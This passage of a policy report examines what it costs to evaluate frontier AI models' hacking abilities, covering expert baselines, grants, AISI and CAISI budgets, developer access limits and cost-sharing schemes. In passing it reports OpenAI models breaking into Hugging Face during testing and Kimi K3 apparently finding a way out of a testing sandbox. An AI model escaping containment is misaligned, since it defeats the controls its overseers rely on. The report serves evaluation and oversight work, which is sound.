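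By this method, the best AI agents of March 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, from June of that year, put it at six minutes using estimated human times. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, later acknowledged that those estimates had relied heavily on AI assistance. The difference in human times explains only part of the tenfold gap, because the June study also used different tasks and gave each model one attempt. Still, it would be a mistake to compare cyber horizons from different studies without checking where the human times came from.

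### The shortage of long baselines

Most evaluators have estimated how long an expert would take on their longest tasks, where a timed attempt costs the most, instead of measuring it. AISI has only a few timed baselines for the six long tasks behind its longer horizon estimates.

For AISI's six long tasks, finding people who are skilled enough to finish and free to spend a day or two on each attempt may be a bigger obstacle than money. If the tasks take ten hours each on average, three successful baselines for each would cost about $29,000 on the same assumptions as before.

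Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt, even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, so better baselines for them would also help less than they once would have. Timing more experts would give a more precise estimate of how long the tasks take people, but wouldn't show how much longer a task the model could handle. AISI would need longer tasks to measure that, and each would cost more to baseline.

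METR has the same shortage. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks, and the confidence interval does not account for consistent errors in the times for the other 26.

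Timing people on those 26 tasks would take about 1,000 hours, or $100,000, even if each task lasted only eight hours. METR would still have too few tasks for the newest models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

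## Project and institutional budgets: what different evaluators have to spend

Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, spent about $70,000 on a whole study, less than it would cost to time experts on METR's 26 unmeasured tasks. AISI has at least £60 million a year, more than a thousand times as much, though that budget covers many risks besides hacking. University projects and CAISI fall in between. Nearly all of these organisations can afford to run an existing test on a new model, but building a new test can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few of them could afford to keep building replacements.

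### One small study and its accounts

The Lyptus study grew out of work that Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters, did in 2025 alongside a job as a software engineer. Peters left models he couldn't afford out of that first version. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, estimated that a lack of funding limited Peters to a day and a half of research a week, according to a comment on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Becker gave Peters $32,000 in September 2025 and another $41,000 in November through Manifund, a website that gives chosen experts money to award as grants.

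Lyptus published the larger study in April 2026. It tested models on 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals to establish how long the tasks take humans. With 2 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of about three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The rerun also gave the model a second chance at those tasks, so the larger budget may not explain the whole gain. The Decoder reports that models' time horizons at the lower budget had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

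Peters later published rounded accounts, in a comment on Manifund's *Measuring attack selection as an emergent capability*:

| Cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $50,000 | 67% |
| Model credits | $10,000 | 13% |
| Expert participants | $10,000 | 13% |
| Infrastructure, tools and operations | $5,000 | 7% |
| Sum of the four items | $75,000 | 100% |

Peters gives the total as about $70,000, but the rounded items add up to $75,000. The shares here use the higher figure.

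The grants also had to cover about $20,000 for Peters's move into the field, including some unrelated research. That brings the total to $90,000–$95,000, but the two grants provided only $73,000. Lyptus's next funding request included $20,000 in back pay for the founder, which roughly matches the gap, so Peters in effect covered it by deferring his own wages.

Costs other than pay grew the most. The original budgets for the two grants set aside $10,500 for credits, tools and outside specialists, but Lyptus spent about $25,000 on them.

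Even so, the study was cheap per task, at roughly $250, partly because Lyptus didn't have to invent the tasks. It drew on seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench and CVE-Bench, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

Lyptus Research also bought little expert time. It offered up to $100 an hour and asked for at least 6 to 12 hours in its advert for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*. If everyone earned the top rate, $10,000 paid for 100 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. Three successful baselines for a single 20-hour task would take about 60 of those hours. The experts can't have been timed on every long task, so Lyptus must have relied partly on estimates or on times from other sources.

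A limit of 2 million tokens per attempt kept the model bill down. AISI's range attempts with Claude Opus cost an average of 85 cents per million tokens. At that price, one attempt at all 291 tasks would cost at most about $500 per model. Five attempts at each task would cost $14,550 at $10 per attempt, the average for AISI's 50-million-token runs. That is more than Lyptus spent on credits for all the models in the study combined.

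Peters had also budgeted low pay for himself, at $8,000 a month. At that rate, $50,000 covers about six months of one person's work. An employer paying $15,000 a month, including overheads, would have spent about $94,000 on the same labour.

Becker, who had funded the study and so was not a neutral judge, thought its result compared well with AISI's similar work. The two organisations' trends are at least close. In February, AISI estimated that 80% horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on different tasks.

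The weakness was that the tasks soon became too easy. Becker's best guess was that the newest models would solve nearly all of them, and Peters agreed that this would happen at larger token budgets. In a funding request shortly after publication, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus Research wrote that it was out of money and asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months.

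Becker recommended the full amount and urged Peters to ask for more, partly so that Lyptus would spend less time raising money. Peters then drew up two six-month budgets, of $300,000 and $600,000, which also covered research outside cyber security. The larger one included $160,000 for salaries for the cyber work, about three times what the first study had spent on salaries. It also included $150,000 each for model credits and outside experts, in both cases fifteen times what the first study had spent. Salaries would fall from two-thirds of the cost of the cyber work to about one-third.

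Most of the extra money for experts would go to professional red teams, who attack an organisation with its consent to find its weaknesses. Peters wanted to compare them with AI agents on real company networks. He put the price of two professionals at about $30,000 a week, or $375 an hour each for a 40-hour week. That is nearly four times the top rate in the first study, and one week would have used 41% of the original two grants. The larger budget allowed for two or three such engagements, with the companies being tested paying part of the bill.

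Lyptus preferred this kind of study to building harder benchmark tasks because, as Peters acknowledged, it didn't have enough offensive security expertise in house. A group in that position has to hire experts or find a partner that has them.

### Grants for building new tests

Projects that build their own targets have much larger budgets. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave New York University $2,077,350 for a defensive cyber benchmark, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. At the start of January 2026, the university and its partner, New Foundry, had published three scenarios and planned to release a fourth that month. If the whole grant went on those four, each would cost about $519,000. The real cost per scenario is probably lower, because the money also paid for software that the team can reuse.

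Alex Leader, who leads that project, has proposed an offensive counterpart with 25 to 40 scenarios. They would cover a whole attack, from studying the target to stealing its data, and would measure whether the agent avoided detection. Leader asked for $2.85 million to $3.85 million in *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*. That is about $114,000 per scenario if the minimum pays for 25, or $96,000 if the maximum pays for 40.

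About 85% of the money would pay technical partners, who include former US military cyber operators, to design the scenarios, build the infrastructure and check that the attacks work. Another 5% would go to project leadership and consultants.

The last 10%, or $285,000 with the minimum budget, would have to cover hosting, computing, model access, legal work and administration. Testing ten models on 25 scenarios, with ten attempts per model on each scenario at $85 an attempt, would cost $212,500, so the plan is feasible at AISI's range prices. That would leave only $72,500 for the other items, and a model with more expensive tokens could use it up.

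Leader had raised nothing by the start of January 2026, with 36 days left before the deadline, but the proposal is still useful as an estimate by someone who has managed a similar project.

The New York grant came from a call for proposals to test AI agents on realistic tasks. The same call supported at least three other cyber benchmarks:

- Stanford University received $2,937,000 for a team led by Percy Liang, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*.
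- The University of Maryland received $1,721,079 over two years, or about $860,000 a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Maryland LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*.
- Straumli, a much smaller organisation, received $400,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

The three university grants average about $2.2 million. This is a good guide to what one foundation would pay for an ambitious benchmark, but a typical university group may have less. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme that offers at most £200,000 per project. At the late-2026 exchange rate that is about $268,000, less than the $300,000 assumed earlier for building one range.

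A large grant also pays for more than benchmark tasks. The Maryland team plans to develop both agents that can carry out a complete defensive workflow and the benchmarks to test them, according to UMIACS's *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security*. At $100 an hour, the estimated 1,300 hours of work on BountyBench would cost less than 5% of a grant the size of Stanford's. The rest could support researchers for years, run many models or pay for several benchmarks.

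Non-profits vary just as widely. METR's spending on human baselines alone, over $150,000, was about twice the cost of the whole Lyptus study.

### AISI and CAISI

AISI's budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain AISI's existing operations, according to DSIT (2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spends the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

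Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the extra £120 million at $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it could use to run open-weight models without paying a provider for tokens. Cyber misuse is one of seven example research areas it lists. An even split of £60 million would give each area £8.6 million, or about $11.5 million. The real share for cyber may be quite different, but this rough figure is about the size of CAISI's entire budget.

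CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11.0 million, while the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its job. These estimates may count different things. Even the highest is less than a fifth of AISI's £60 million.

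The White House wants to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, partly to test commercial AI systems for cyber risks and analyse leading Chinese models. A separate bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI should get more, as FedScoop reports.

Neither increase was certain in late 2026. The White House's request and the House's spending proposal would both cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%, even as funding grew for CAISI, which is part of NIST. In mid-November the House and Senate still disagreed about science spending, with a deadline of 11 December (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

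CAISI may also struggle to hire quickly, even with the money to do so. NIST describes its teams as small, requires employees to be US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The centre also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July 2026 after three months and was temporarily replaced by the head of NIST, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

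### Developers

For the largest developers, the tokens for a cyber test are a minor expense. The UK's October package included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, more than three times AISI's planned budget for a year. The credits are for biology and probably cost the developers less than their face value, but the estimated $5,650 for one run of AISI's suite and a cyber range is still far smaller.

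Spending more on tests does not always give a developer a clear answer. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for cyber security that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI first applied those safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex*). A developer can respond to an inconclusive test by adding safeguards, but an outside evaluator can only pay for more testing or report that it doesn't know.

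### What each budget could buy

The next table compares these budgets against four purchases, using prices from earlier sections. Each of the first three purchases is for testing ten models.

| Purchase | Cost | Reported prices | Arithmetic and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CTF suite | $425 | $42.47 to run GPT-5.5 on Cybench | The same price for all ten models |
| Private suite with 50 million tokens per attempt | $240,000 | $10 average per attempt | 96 tasks, each taking 20 hours to build at $100 an hour, and five attempts per task |
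| New range | $308,500 | $85 per attempt | Four people for five months at $15,000 a month each, and ten attempts per model |
| Expert baselines for ten 20-hour tasks | $96,000 | $100 an hour | Three successes per task, 1.6 attempts per success |

The second table shows how much of each budget these purchases would take. All the percentages are calculated. The budgets are reported figures, except that Maryland's is half of a two-year grant and AISI's is converted from pounds.

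| Budget | Public suite | Private suite | New range | Expert baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, $73,000 in two grants | 0.6% | 329% | 423% | 132% |
| Straumli, $400,000 grant | 0.1% | 60% | 77% | 24% |
| Maryland, about $860,000 a year | Under 0.1% | 28% | 36% | 11% |
| CAISI, $11.0 million a year | Under 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| AISI, about $80 million a year | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

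Any of these organisations could run a public suite on every important new model. Lyptus could also have run AISI's private suite on 15 models for its $73,000, if AISI had shared the tasks and someone else had paid the staff. Lyptus could not have afforded to build a suite of that size.

The four purchases together cost about $645,000, which is three-quarters of Maryland's yearly grant money but only 6% of CAISI's budget. Judging by budget alone, a government institute can easily afford a full set of tests, even after paying for its other work.

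But if the institute has to keep replacing the tests, five teams building a new range every month would cost $3.6 million a year on the earlier assumptions. That is a third of CAISI's current budget, 13% of the $28.0 million it may receive and about 4% of AISI's £60 million.

Longer attempts would have a similar effect. The hypothetical suite of 20 tasks, at a billion tokens each, costs $170,000 per model at the Claude Opus price, so testing ten models would cost $1.7 million. That is about 2% of AISI's yearly budget, 15% of CAISI's, and almost all of the Maryland team's two-year grant.

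## Surveys and testimony: who does the testing and what holds others back

Developers run about two-thirds of the evaluations that appear in their system cards. Outside evaluators say cost is one reason they don't do more. They also describe short testing windows, usage limits and safeguards that block their tests, and a larger budget does little to solve these problems.

### Who appears in the system cards

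*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) covers 75 public system cards for leading models. The researchers traced every evaluation the cards cite to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. They mapped 519 evaluations, or about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of them (about 353), and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, about two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test. The evaluators' other funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Overall, the funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. The researchers made this comparison because a small network can look concentrated by chance.

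The mapping's headline figures combine all kinds of evaluation, so the 68% may not hold for hands-on hacking tests. A simple count also gives a static question set the same weight as a cyber range.

System cards show only the tests that a developer chooses to cite. They leave out confidential work and most tests that outsiders run after a model's release, such as AISI's and Irregular's tests of GLM-5.2. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) searched directly for outside work and found 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers subjects such as bias and privacy, examined 186 developers' release reports and 248 outside sources.

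A report can contain several evaluations, so combining these counts with the 519 would not give a corrected share. But outsiders clearly publish far more than the system cards suggest. The cards are a better guide to whose work developers use when they release a model than to how much outsiders publish.

Neither kind of survey can show why a test is missing, because an evaluator leaves no record whether it ran out of money or never got access to the model.

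### The argument that cost decides who can test

In an April 2026 article on Hugging Face, members of the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation data, argue that testing now costs enough to change who can do it. They say universities, government institutes and journalists who try to test agents independently now run out of money before they meet a technical obstacle. If only developers can afford reliable results, no one else will be able to check their models.

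Their main example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Some of that money was wasted because the team had to discard all the results from one customer-service scaffold after finding that it had leaked test data to the agents.

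Some individual tests are also expensive. One run of GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, cost up to $2,829, which can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and costs about $9,500 per agent, including grading. Running it three times on each of six models would cost about $171,000. OpenAI created a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one.

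Shi and colleagues give a more recent example from software engineering. A single pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models, and a team developing an agent may need dozens of passes.

High prices are not new, though. The same article puts the cost of HELM, a 2022 comparison of 30 models on static tests, at roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model, compared with $4,400 for the Leaderboard. In 2025, *Benchmarking Costs Climb* already warned that small labs would struggle to check developers' results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o. The stronger part of the EvalEval argument is that evaluators learned to shrink static tests a hundredfold but have found no comparable saving for tests of agents.

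The $40,000 also covers a whole leaderboard. Ndzomga calculates that testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800, which many research groups could pay. Ndzomga's total of $46,000 for 242 benchmark runs comes from the Leaderboard's own records, after the team had added more runs, so it does not independently confirm the $40,000, although the EvalEval article presents it that way.

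Evaluators can sometimes save money without losing accuracy. On one web-navigation benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while a different agent using GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. This comparison helps with choosing a good agent, but it is less useful for finding out what Claude Sonnet 4 can do, because the cheaper agent used a different model.

### How far the figures apply to cyber tests

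None of the Leaderboard's $40,000 paid for cyber tests. Kapoor and colleagues left cyber security out of the first version and plan to widen the Leaderboard's scope later.

The Leaderboard's average run used about 115,000 tokens. AISI allows up to 50 million for a hard CTF and 100 million for a range, roughly 400 to 900 times as many. The difference in price is much smaller, partly because of caching. The Leaderboard's runs averaged $1.84, while AISI's CTF attempts with the 50-million-token limit averaged $10, about 5 times as much, and its range attempts with Claude Opus averaged about $85, or 46 times as much.

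Small cyber tests are cheaper than general ones. GPT-5.5's attempts at Cybench cost 36 cents each, a fifth of the Leaderboard average. That average therefore overstates the cost of simple CTFs, and it greatly understates the cost of ranges.

The larger difference is that the Leaderboard's reported cost is for computing, because it used existing benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote their shared software, and now takes hours. A new cyber test also needs new targets, which cost more than the tokens. In the earlier $240,000 estimate for building a private suite and testing ten models on it, construction accounts for $192,000 and tokens for $48,000.

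The EvalEval argument therefore applies to cyber security mainly when an evaluator wants to build a hard new test or make many attempts at long tasks. It does not explain why so few outsiders appear in system cards, since for many models, running an existing suite costs at most a few thousand dollars.

### What evaluators told Axios

In July 2026, evaluators described three problems to Axios:

- Some had far less time with a model before its release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks.
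- Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limited how much they could use it, so they soon reached the cap and could not finish large tests in time.
- Tests that could measure the newest models' security skills were becoming too expensive to build, as larger tests used more computing.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks all three arise because developers give access voluntarily. An evaluator who wants to see the next model has to "stay on their good side", and so has little power to demand more time or a better connection.

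Chan's explanation fits the first two problems well, because the developer alone sets the dates and the limits, but it fits the third less well. A developer could reduce an evaluator's costs by providing free tokens or sharing its own tests, but a legal right to test a model would not provide a range or lower the price of an unpublished vulnerability.

The Axios article names few of its testers and gives no figures for the usage limits. The short testing windows are better documented. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.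 Both Claude models date from 2025, so these cases show that windows were already short but not that they have become shorter.

In some places, outside assessment is no longer purely voluntary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the EU code and to an Illinois law, SB 315. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to have an outside auditor check every year that they comply. But the developer hires the auditor, and a compliance audit is not a hands-on cyber test. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

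### What money can and cannot buy

An evaluator with enough money can buy some of what it needs, but for a closed model it depends on the developer for the rest.

| What the evaluator needs | Who controls it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, hosting and expert time | Anyone who can pay | The test is smaller or easier |
| Access before release | The developer | Results arrive when attackers may already have the model |
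| High usage limits | The developer | The evaluator makes too few attempts |
| Cyber safeguards switched off | The developer | Refusals look like failures |
| A fixed version of the model | The developer or hosting provider | Later runs may test a different model |

Usage limits can stop a test that the evaluator could easily afford. AISI's 96 narrow tasks, with five attempts each and 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 24 billion tokens. Suppose a developer's connection allows one million tokens per minute:

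> 24 billion tokens ÷ 1 million per minute = 24,000 minutes, or about 17 days

If two evaluators share the connection equally, each needs 33 days. The average bill is still only about $4,800, and more money would not finish the test sooner. The time depends on which tokens the limit counts as well as on its size. If cached tokens don't count, and make up 95.5% of the total as in the earlier range estimate, one evaluator with sole use of the connection could finish in about 18 hours.

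Developers have reasons for these limits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting evaluators' time and number of requests when they see sensitive material, to make it harder to extract much of it. Charnock and colleagues note that outside tests take up a developer's staff time, and that a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model in a real attack. They think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of what each evaluator does.

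Safeguards distort results more directly, because an evaluator limited to the public version of a model may be measuring its filters instead of its ability. Charnock and colleagues write that the developer can avoid this by providing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or by turning off the separate filters that screen requests and answers.

The effect can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Cybench rose from 9% to 87% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, with the same spending limit in both runs. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the runs took place on different dates and that OpenAI's systems may also have changed between them. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. But Sol had refused most of its attempts in the first run, so fewer refusals most likely explain most of its gain.

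This was the first tier of verification, and a higher tier unlocks a special cyber version of GPT-5.5. It applied to a model already on sale, so it did not provide early access.

The problem in the last row of the table affects anyone who wants to repeat a test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice. Services that connect users to several providers could also supply differently compressed versions of the same model. An evaluator can avoid these differences by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but that isn't possible with a closed model.

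### Which constraint binds each kind of evaluator

**Developers** have the models and can afford the tokens, but they lack hard enough tests and secure places to run them. Cisco, which makes security-focused open models, built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the clearest evidence that containment is also a problem. This evidence is fairly strong because both examples come from developers' own work.

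Among **government institutes** that regularly test leading models, AISI is the best funded, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), but in September 2026 it lost early access to several of them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, which *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes as a first. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

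The US government reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue, but would not promise a permanent arrangement because Britain relies on another country's technology.

AISI's own security was the other constraint that stopped it from testing, and neither constraint was its budget. After the incident that led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests, several teams worked on the security changes it needed. It resumed most testing around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

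CAISI, by contrast, is probably limited mainly by money and staff, since its budget is much smaller than AISI's and its teams are small. Access seems to be less of a problem. The White House wanted CAISI or other US authorities to see new models first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release. The conclusion about money and staff is inferred from CAISI's resources, and there is no known case of a test it had to drop.

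**Commercial evaluators** can pass their costs on only if a client will pay. EquiStamp, whose client wanted a test with unpublished vulnerabilities, is held back by the price of realistic targets, although the evidence for this is one executive's account. Irregular tests leading models on its own private challenges, but needs harder ones as models reach perfect scores.

**Non-profits** face different obstacles depending on their size. Lyptus Research ran out of money soon after publishing its main study. For METR and Apollo Research, which are better established, access has mattered more than money. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that deeper access and broader analysis let METR put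 an upper limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

Access for these groups has improved since the Axios article. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

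NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the OpenAI pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The pilot also focuses on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work, so it may do little for an evaluator who wants to run a hacking test.

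**Universities** are limited by both money and access to models. They can run a public test suite cheaply, but building a realistic one takes a grant or a large team, and repeated long attempts would strain even a good grant. They also usually test the public version of a model after its release, when safeguards can block the test. The evidence on money is reasonably good and comes from construction records and grants. The EvalEval article's claim that universities are already priced out rests on general agent tests and is too strong for cyber tests as a whole.

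### What small groups have published

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer ran their main comparison, of eight models on Cybench, for about $331 in tokens. It shows how much success each dollar buys, which models refuse the work and where a higher spending limit helps. When the limit per attempt rose from 80 cents to $2.10, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 19 percentage points and GPT-5.5 gained fewer than three.

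Dawson and Wood, a team of two, spent $345 on the counted runs in their stealth test, which measured something an ordinary CTF score does not show. Lyptus Research spent far more, but still little by a government institute's standards. Its estimate of how fast models are improving was close to AISI's.

Small groups are freest to test open-weight models, since they don't need a developer's permission. DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused in 117 attempts at Cybench and solved 86% of the tasks, not far behind GPT-5.5's 94%. Anyone can repeat that test for about $50.

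These groups saved money by using short attempts, small targets or tasks that others had built. Cybench's tasks are public, and the best scores are already so high that it can measure little further progress. The studies also tested models that were already available. Defenders can use the results to learn what an attacker could do with those models today, but a developer needs results for its next model before deciding whether to release it.

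## Ways of sharing the cost, and what they do to independence

Kassianik and colleagues paid only for tokens and hosting when they ran Cybench, because others had already written its tasks. Few evaluators cover every cost themselves, and the main ways of sharing costs limit their independence in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it covers | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
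| Free access or credits | The developer | Tokens, sometimes desks and equipment | Wages, targets |
| Paid evaluation | The developer | Wages and testing | Evidence of independence |
| Commission or grant | A government | One study or one new test | Model access, money for the next project |
| Joint government testing | Each institute's own government | Shared ranges and staff | Access to closed models |
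| Philanthropic or industry fund | Foundations, donors, developers | One new test | Upkeep and replacement |
| Shared tools and open benchmarks | Whoever built them | Much of the building cost | Tokens, hosting, staff |

### Money and help from developers

METR's work inside Anthropic is an example of in-kind help. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

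Free tokens cover only a small part of such a team's costs. At the $15,000 per person per month assumed earlier, six people cost $90,000 a month. One run of AISI's suite and a cyber range costs about $5,650 at list prices, or 6% of that. Access to the model is worth more to an evaluator than free tokens, because only the developer can provide it.

Anthropic also pays for evaluation. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, about 2.5 times AISI's planned budget and 18 times CAISI's. This spending is only planned, and it would cover much more than hacking tests, but it shows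 how far one developer can outspend the public institutes.

Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It therefore has a commercial interest in the product's reputation as well as in the evaluation contract.

### Money from governments and funds

A government can commission a particular study, as AISI did with RAND's trial of novice hackers, or offer grants for studies that researchers propose. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares the two approaches. Working jointly with contractors makes oversight easier and can bring in classified information, but coordination takes time and money. Grants leave more room for experiments but give the government less control over quality. Quality control matters for cyber tests because a broken task and a task that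 is too hard both produce a score of zero.

Governments can also test together. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so other governments and defenders had results a few days before anyone could download the model.

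The institutes were this quick partly because they used existing tests. One was AISI's range, The Last Ones. The other was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Under the earlier assumptions, building a new range would have cost CAISI about $300,000. The institutes do not say how they divided the work or the cost.

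Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. The model's overall capability score comes from ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider confidence interval than other models' scores.

Funds that pool money from several donors pay mainly for new tests. One such fund is the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists finance. Its *RFP* (2024), issued in November, invited proposals for realistic tests of hacking by AI and for studies of how much AI helps human attackers. The fund planned 8 to 10 grants of $350,000 to $600,000 each across cyber security and biosecurity, or $2.8 million to $6 million in total.

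One of the larger grants would almost cover the $645,000 set of tests priced earlier, but projects could last no more than a year. If a team's new test became saturated in its second year, the team would have to find another funder to pay for a replacement test.

### Shared tools and private tasks

AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software, so other evaluators don't have to write their own. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments publish more such tools to lower the cost of entering the field.

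Shared software can also spread faults. According to Сизов (2026, *Китайський штучний інтелект Кімі пройшов кібертестування*), the American firm Frontier Security ran its own test of Kimi K3 with AISI's free sandboxing software and said the model found a way out of the sandbox. If the weakness was in the software rather than in the firm's set-up, other users would have it too.

Sharing private tasks would save much more than sharing software, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Suppose five evaluators each need a suite that costs $192,000 to build. Five separate suites cost $960,000, so sharing one saves $768,000. If each holder has a 3% chance per year of letting the tasks escape, the chance of a leak rises from 3% with one holder to:

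> 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

When five evaluators share the suite, the expected yearly loss from rebuilding it after a leak is about $27,000, compared with $5,760 for a single holder. Sharing is still far cheaper if the evaluators notice the leak. The greater danger is that they don't, and all five report the same inflated scores.

One holder could instead keep the tasks and run them for the others. This limits the number of copies, but the holder needs staff to run the tasks, and the others can't inspect them for faults. The tasks are also still exposed to the provider of a closed model, which receives the text of every task run on its servers. The evaluator therefore needs the provider's agreement not to keep that text or train on it.

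### Testing in tiers

Evaluators can also save money by giving expensive tests only to the models that need them. A tiered procedure might work like this:

1. Give every new model a cheap screen with a low token limit.
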